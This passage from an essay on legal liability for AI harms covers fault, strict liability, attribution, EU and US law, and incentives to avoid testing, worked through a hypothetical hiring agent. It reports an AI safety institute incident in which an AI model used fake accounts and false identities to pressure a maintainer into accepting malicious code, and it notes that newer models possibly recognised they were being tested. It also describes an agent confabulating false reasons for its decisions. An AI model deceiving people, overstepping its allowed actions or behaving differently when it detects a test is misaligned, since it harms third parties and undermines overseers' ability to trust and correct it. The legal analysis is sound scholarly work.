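Under the rule, the institute is most responsible for the agents' opportunity to reach outsiders, because it knew that internet access was on and could have restricted it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Anthropic is most responsible for the model's readiness to act as it did, since it could examine and retrain the model, but it is harder to show that Anthropic could change that readiness. Newer Claude models misbehaved much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*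 (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, and that the institute can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test.

The maintainer did not help set up the test and stood to gain nothing from it. If he had approved the code, he would have been the last person to act and easy to blame.

### When nobody could have known

Even a good rule for assigning responsibility doesn't fully account for some harms. Suppose the hiring agent marks people down if their CV has two columns and mentions a career break, though neither feature matters alone. Both companies have tested schools, layouts, career breaks and many other features, one at a time, and found nothing. A technician discovers the effect by accident a year later, after a few applicants have missed out on interviews because of it.

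Testing every combination would not have been worth the effort. A list of 200 features contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Even if the companies could test every pair, a threshold with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but make a rare effect easier to miss. Neither company could reasonably have known about the problem, so neither is to blame, even though the applicants received worse treatment than they should have.

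Matthias would be right to call this a gap in culpability. The gap alone doesn't rule out using the agent, because human recruiters also have biases that nobody finds, but one agent can repeat the same mistake for every employer that leases it. The gap is easier to accept when someone can make up for the harm, as is often possible with a lost interview. Nobody can make up for a death in Sparrow's example, so people have a much stronger reason to keep poorly understood agents away from decisions that could cause irreparable harm.

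Making up for harm without being to blame is a familiar idea. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him, but they would think less of him if he felt no more than a bystander does. The companies don't have to feel anything, but like the driver, they have a connection to the harm that bystanders lack, because they chose to run the agent and profit from it.

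The institute's response in July shows that people can repair harm before they agree on what caused it. The institute stopped the tests, notified the platform that hosted the project, helped remove what the agents had left there and contacted other people affected. It published its account months before anyone had studied the model's reasoning in detail, and that study still hasn't established the cause.

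To put things right in the hiring case, the employer should first tell applicants that an agent screened their applications and what went wrong, then have someone who hasn't seen the agent's verdict assess them again. Without being told, applicants wouldn't know there was anything to complain about. Brown and Yamoah describe a similar problem in tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify a patient's X-ray before any clinician looks at it. Patients do not learn that software was involved and have no formal way to ask a person to check.

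If the job is no longer available, the employer could offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy or pay something for the lost chance. It should also search its records for other applicants with the same two features, and the developer should warn its other customers. When they sign the lease, the two companies can agree how to split the cost, so that no applicant has to wait while they argue.

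## How does the law treat harm from processes nobody was aware of?

Courts regularly order people to pay for harm they neither intended nor noticed, as when a driver misses a red light. They do so on three main grounds. Under *fault* liability, a court asks what a reasonable person would have checked. Under *strict liability* for products, it asks whether the product was defective. Under *attribution*, it treats an agent's acts on a company's behalf as the company's own. Criminal courts give more weight to what the accused was aware of, as the Parks ruling on sleepwalking illustrates, but the rejected applicant wants a remedy and would bring a civil claim.

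### Fault and reasonable care

California's general rule is typical. People are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as well as those they cause on purpose, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The standard is objective, so a company can't avoid liability by showing that nobody there thought of the problem. The claimant has to prove negligence, including that harm of this kind was foreseeable.

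What the hiring agent can report matters only indirectly. Both companies could easily have tested the agent by swapping the school names, and a reasonable company would run that test even if the agent's explanations were sensible. A claim based on fault would probably fail if the harm came from the combined effect of two columns and a career break, because no reasonable programme of tests would have found that effect.

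Developers may also argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the network produced it in a new or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this argument would misplace responsibility. That seems right for the hiring agent, because unintended preferences are a known kind of fault in such systems. But courts can't describe the foreseeable harm too broadly. If foreseeing that "the system might make a mistake" were enough, almost every harm would be foreseeable, and fault-based liability would become strict liability.

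California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* rules out a related defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, enacted in 2025 through AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, cited cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), but the rule isn't limited to such harms.

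AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The hiring agent's developer could not argue that the agent had formed its preference for certain schools on its own, but could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the preference. Lawyers will probably try to present the first argument as the second.

### Strict liability for defective products

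A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this principle to software as well as physical goods. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it. A program that rewrites an agent's notes could therefore make the agent defective even if neither the manufacturer nor the agent was aware of it, because their awareness is not part of the test.

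Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the cause lies inside a network. The directive helps them in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if that is proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
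- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for background processes, because even complete access to a network's activations may not reveal why it produced a result.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that existing scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is narrower than one based on reasonable care. A technician with the right pair of CVs could have found the effect of two columns and a career break, so the defence would probably fail even though neither company was careless. The test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates, so a developer that keeps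 updating an agent has reason to keep up with new methods of inspection.

The directive doesn't help most rejected applicants, because a missed interview isn't a type of harm it covers. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It would matter much more if an agent sorting hospital referrals delayed a patient's treatment because of the layout of a letter.

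When the directive applies, companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. This conflicts with the suggestion in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that terms and conditions make users responsible for using a tool safely. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

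In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The *AI LEAD Act*, a federal bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private people sue. It has separate sections on developers and deployers.

### Attributing an agent's acts and knowledge to a company

A company can be liable for what its AI system does, much as an employer is liable for a delivery driver. The system isn't a legal person or an employee, but courts can treat its actions as part of the company's own conduct.

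*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused his claim and denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

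The tribunal did not need to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, or whether anyone at the airline knew about it. Its decision does not bind other courts. The decision also rested on both attribution and fault, since the airline lost partly because it had been careless.

Knowledge is harder to attribute than acts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the deals and argued that the trader who profited must have known about the mistake. No person knew about the deals when the programs made them, so a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the deals took place. He had not known that the other side would be mistaken, so the exchange had no right to cancel.

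A rule that requires actual knowledge can protect a company whose system has a hidden preference, because the agent's inability to report the influence makes it less likely that anyone at the company found out. A probe might show that a hiring agent's activations contain information about an applicant's ethnic origin, but that would not prove the developer knew the agent was using it.

Some laws avoid the problem by not requiring anyone to be aware. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

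### Judging AI by objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, want to use objective standards much more widely. They start from the fact that many legal rules depend on a state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape such a rule by giving a person's job to a program. Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to prevent this:

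1. *Ascribed intention.* Where a rule needs an intention, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.
2. *Objective conduct.* Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If a stricter standard already applies to humans, it should apply to programs too.

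Ayres and Balkin's second proposal can make a company liable for a program's conduct when a person who did the same thing would not be. In American law, someone who defames a public figure is liable only if he knew that the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This rule protects people who might otherwise be too frightened to speak. A program can't be frightened into silence and has no political liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the rule to programs. They compare a chatbot that falsely accuses people of crimes to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. In their view, its developer should have chosen training material carefully, tested the system, filtered its output and warned users.

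Under their approach, it doesn't matter whether the hiring agent could report its preference. The two companies' responsibility depends on whether they did enough to reduce the risk that the agent had one.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a different view of the premise about intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. They don't think this requires making the agent a legal person. Their approach seems to fit the UK AI Security Institute's incident better, because Claude Mythos 5's use of false identities to pressure a software maintainer looks more like deception than a product failure.

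Intention in this sense may not require awareness. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of agency and intention that investigators can use after an accident. These measures are based on what an agent did and could have done, so investigators don't need the agent's account. By such a measure, the hiring agent might count as intending to favour certain schools even though it could not report doing so.

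Ayres and Balkin could reply that they write about present programs and already allow courts to ascribe intentions. Their approach also has the advantage that an injured person can be compensated without anyone having to settle what the agent intended. The objection matters more where the law reserves heavier penalties for deliberate wrongs.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. This could stop an agent from submitting malicious code, since the agent can recognise what it is doing. It would be less useful against a preference the agent can't detect.

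### Duties to keep records and explain decisions

Liability rules apply after harm has occurred, whereas the EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties beforehand. The Act classes systems that filter job applications as high-risk. Developers must build these systems to log events automatically and to allow human oversight. Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and tell applicants that the system is in use. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

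The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them. For uses such as hiring, they would then start by December 2027. An applicant rejected in 2026 may therefore be unable to rely on these duties.

These duties would not automatically expose either hidden influence in the hiring case. A log might record the agent's verdicts without keeping the earlier versions of its notes. An employer that simply forwarded the remark about budgets might believe it had explained the decision when it had not.

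### Proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the boldest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Act's sponsors released it as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

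A preference that nobody knew about is unintended. If the final law requires no proof of carelessness, ignorance would not protect a developer. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the Act as a set of safety rules for frontier AI, so a hiring agent built on a smaller model might fall outside it.

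Other proposals stay closer to fault:

- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- A Senate draft from September would also create a duty of care, but it would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, it might displace AB 316.
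- The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### The applicant's claim in the EU

The applicant's best claim in the EU is probably for discrimination. Favouring certain schools isn't unlawful in itself, but it could be if few people of the applicant's ethnic origin attended them. EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended or noticed the disadvantage.

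The applicant would sue the employer in a national court and present facts that suggest discrimination. If those facts are strong enough, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. The applicant may struggle to find such facts from outside the organization. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that the employer's refusal to give any information could count against it.

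Data protection law, which the product directive leaves intact, may give the applicant more. People subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Swapping the school's name in the application would provide that information.

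The employer would find it hard to argue that its recruiter made the decision if she only passed on the agent's verdicts. In another credit case, from 2023, the Court treated an automated score as a decision because lenders relied on it heavily.

### The applicant's claim in California

An applicant in California could sue the employer under state or federal discrimination law. The federal rule on *disparate impact* resembles the rule on indirect discrimination. The applicant has to show that a particular hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

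If the applicant can't separate the parts of a decision process, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This helps the applicant when nobody can say how a network weighs a school against work experience. AB 316 would also prevent either company from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously.

The applicant might be able to sue the developer too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a claim could proceed against a company whose software screened applications, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

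### What the inspection results would prove

Test results that establish a hidden influence may not establish a legal wrong. In the invented school-name test, the agent selected 40% of applications with a favoured school and 31% of the same applications with another school. Suppose that 20% of applicants from the protected group attended favoured schools, compared with 60% of other applicants, and that their applications are otherwise alike. Their interview rates would be:

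$$0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 31\% = 32.8\%$$

$$0.6 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 31\% = 36.4\%$$

The protected group's rate is about 90% of the other group's. American agencies have traditionally suspected disparate impact when this figure is below roughly 80%, so the employer could argue that the difference is too small. The applicant could reply that, with several thousand applicants, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The discrimination claim is therefore much more open to dispute than the finding that schools matter, which is nearly certain.

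| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts after swapping school names | Schools affect the agent's decisions | This doesn't show harm to a protected group |
| Interview rates for each group | The group is at a disadvantage | The applicants differ in other ways |
| Replays of the rejected application | What decided this case | The replay may differ from the original run |
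| Earlier versions of the note | The nightly program changed its meaning | A bad summary isn't discrimination |
| A probe that detects ethnic origin | The network contains the information | The network may not use it |

The employer could also use the replays. In the invented results, changing only the school made little difference, so the employer could argue that the rewritten note alone would probably have led to the rejection. The applicant could reply that, with the original note, naming a favoured school prevented most of the rejections. The outcome of the case, or at least the amount of compensation, could depend on how the court handled two overlapping causes.

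### A false explanation as a separate wrong

The employer could be separately liable for the agent's remark about budgets. If the applicant asked the employer for the information that EU data protection law requires and received only that remark, the employer would have breached its duty even if the rejection was lawful. To get compensation, the applicant would have to show that the false information caused some damage, such as the cost of an unnecessary course in budgeting.

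In North America, the closest claim is negligent misrepresentation, on which Moffatt won. The applicant would have to show that the employer was careless about the explanation, and that the applicant reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. This is harder to show than it was for Moffatt, because he was a customer asking about a price, while a rejected applicant may have no continuing relationship with the employer.

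A false reason can also be evidence of discrimination. When a human manager gives one, American courts may infer that she is hiding her real motive. That inference is much weaker when an agent confabulates an explanation and a recruiter repeats it in good faith. It becomes stronger if the employer learns that the explanation is wrong and keeps using it.

### Can it be safer not to look?

A company that inspects its agent creates a record of what it knew. If it found the preference for certain schools in March and did nothing until June, the applicant could use the test report to prove that the company knowingly left the problem in place. A lawyer might therefore advise the company not to run the test.

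That advice works best where liability depends on actual knowledge. A company that fails to test can still be negligent, and strict liability doesn't depend on knowledge at all. Even so, a company may gain by not looking, because its victims may never find out that it harmed them. A simplified calculation shows why. Testing pays for itself only if

$$c + pF < pqL$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the test, $p$ is the chance that the agent has a harmful flaw, and $F$ is the cost of fixing it. $L$ is what the company would owe if it left the flaw in place and lost in court, and $q$ is the chance that victims would discover the flaw and win.

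Suppose the test costs €20,000, the chance of a flaw is 20%, fixing it costs €50,000 and the company could owe €1 million. Testing and fixing any flaw then costs €30,000 on average. If victims have a 10% chance of discovering the flaw and winning, testing saves the company only €20,000 in damages on average, so it has a financial reason not to test even under strict liability. If their chance is 30%, testing saves €60,000 in damages. Notices to applicants, logs and disclosure orders encourage companies to look because they make it more likely that victims will find out.

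The calculation leaves out people the agent has already harmed. A company that tests an agent after a year of use may discover that it owes compensation to hundreds of earlier applicants, which gives it a further reason not to test.

Under the EU's product directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence it has, but a company that never tested its agent has no results to disclose. The directive's presumption for technically difficult cases may still help the claimant. California's employment regulations deal with missing tests more directly. Since October 2025, courts have been able to consider whether an employer tested an automated hiring system for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years.

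Lawmakers can also protect companies that test honestly. In *Liability rules and standards*, NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, asks whether safe harbours could keep liability from discouraging research and accountability work. American credit law already has a narrow version, which lets a lender keep the results of certain tests for discrimination confidential if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation. Ordinary loan records aren't protected, so a rejected applicant can still use them to prove a claim.

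Broader liability protections can leave injured people without compensation. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published safety protocols and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually requires awareness of a risk, so this rule could give developers a reason not to investigate particular dangers. The requirement to publish protocols would only partly offset that incentive.

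Independent researchers could reduce a company's control over what anyone finds out. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a legal safe harbour for outside research on generative AI and rewards for people who report safety problems. In the hiring case, a researcher could run the school-name test without waiting for either company to decide it was worthwhile.

A sensible rule would limit the use of a company's own test results as proof of blame if the company promptly fixed the problem and told the people affected. The rule would not excuse the company from compensating them, and it would not protect a company that found the preference and left it in place.
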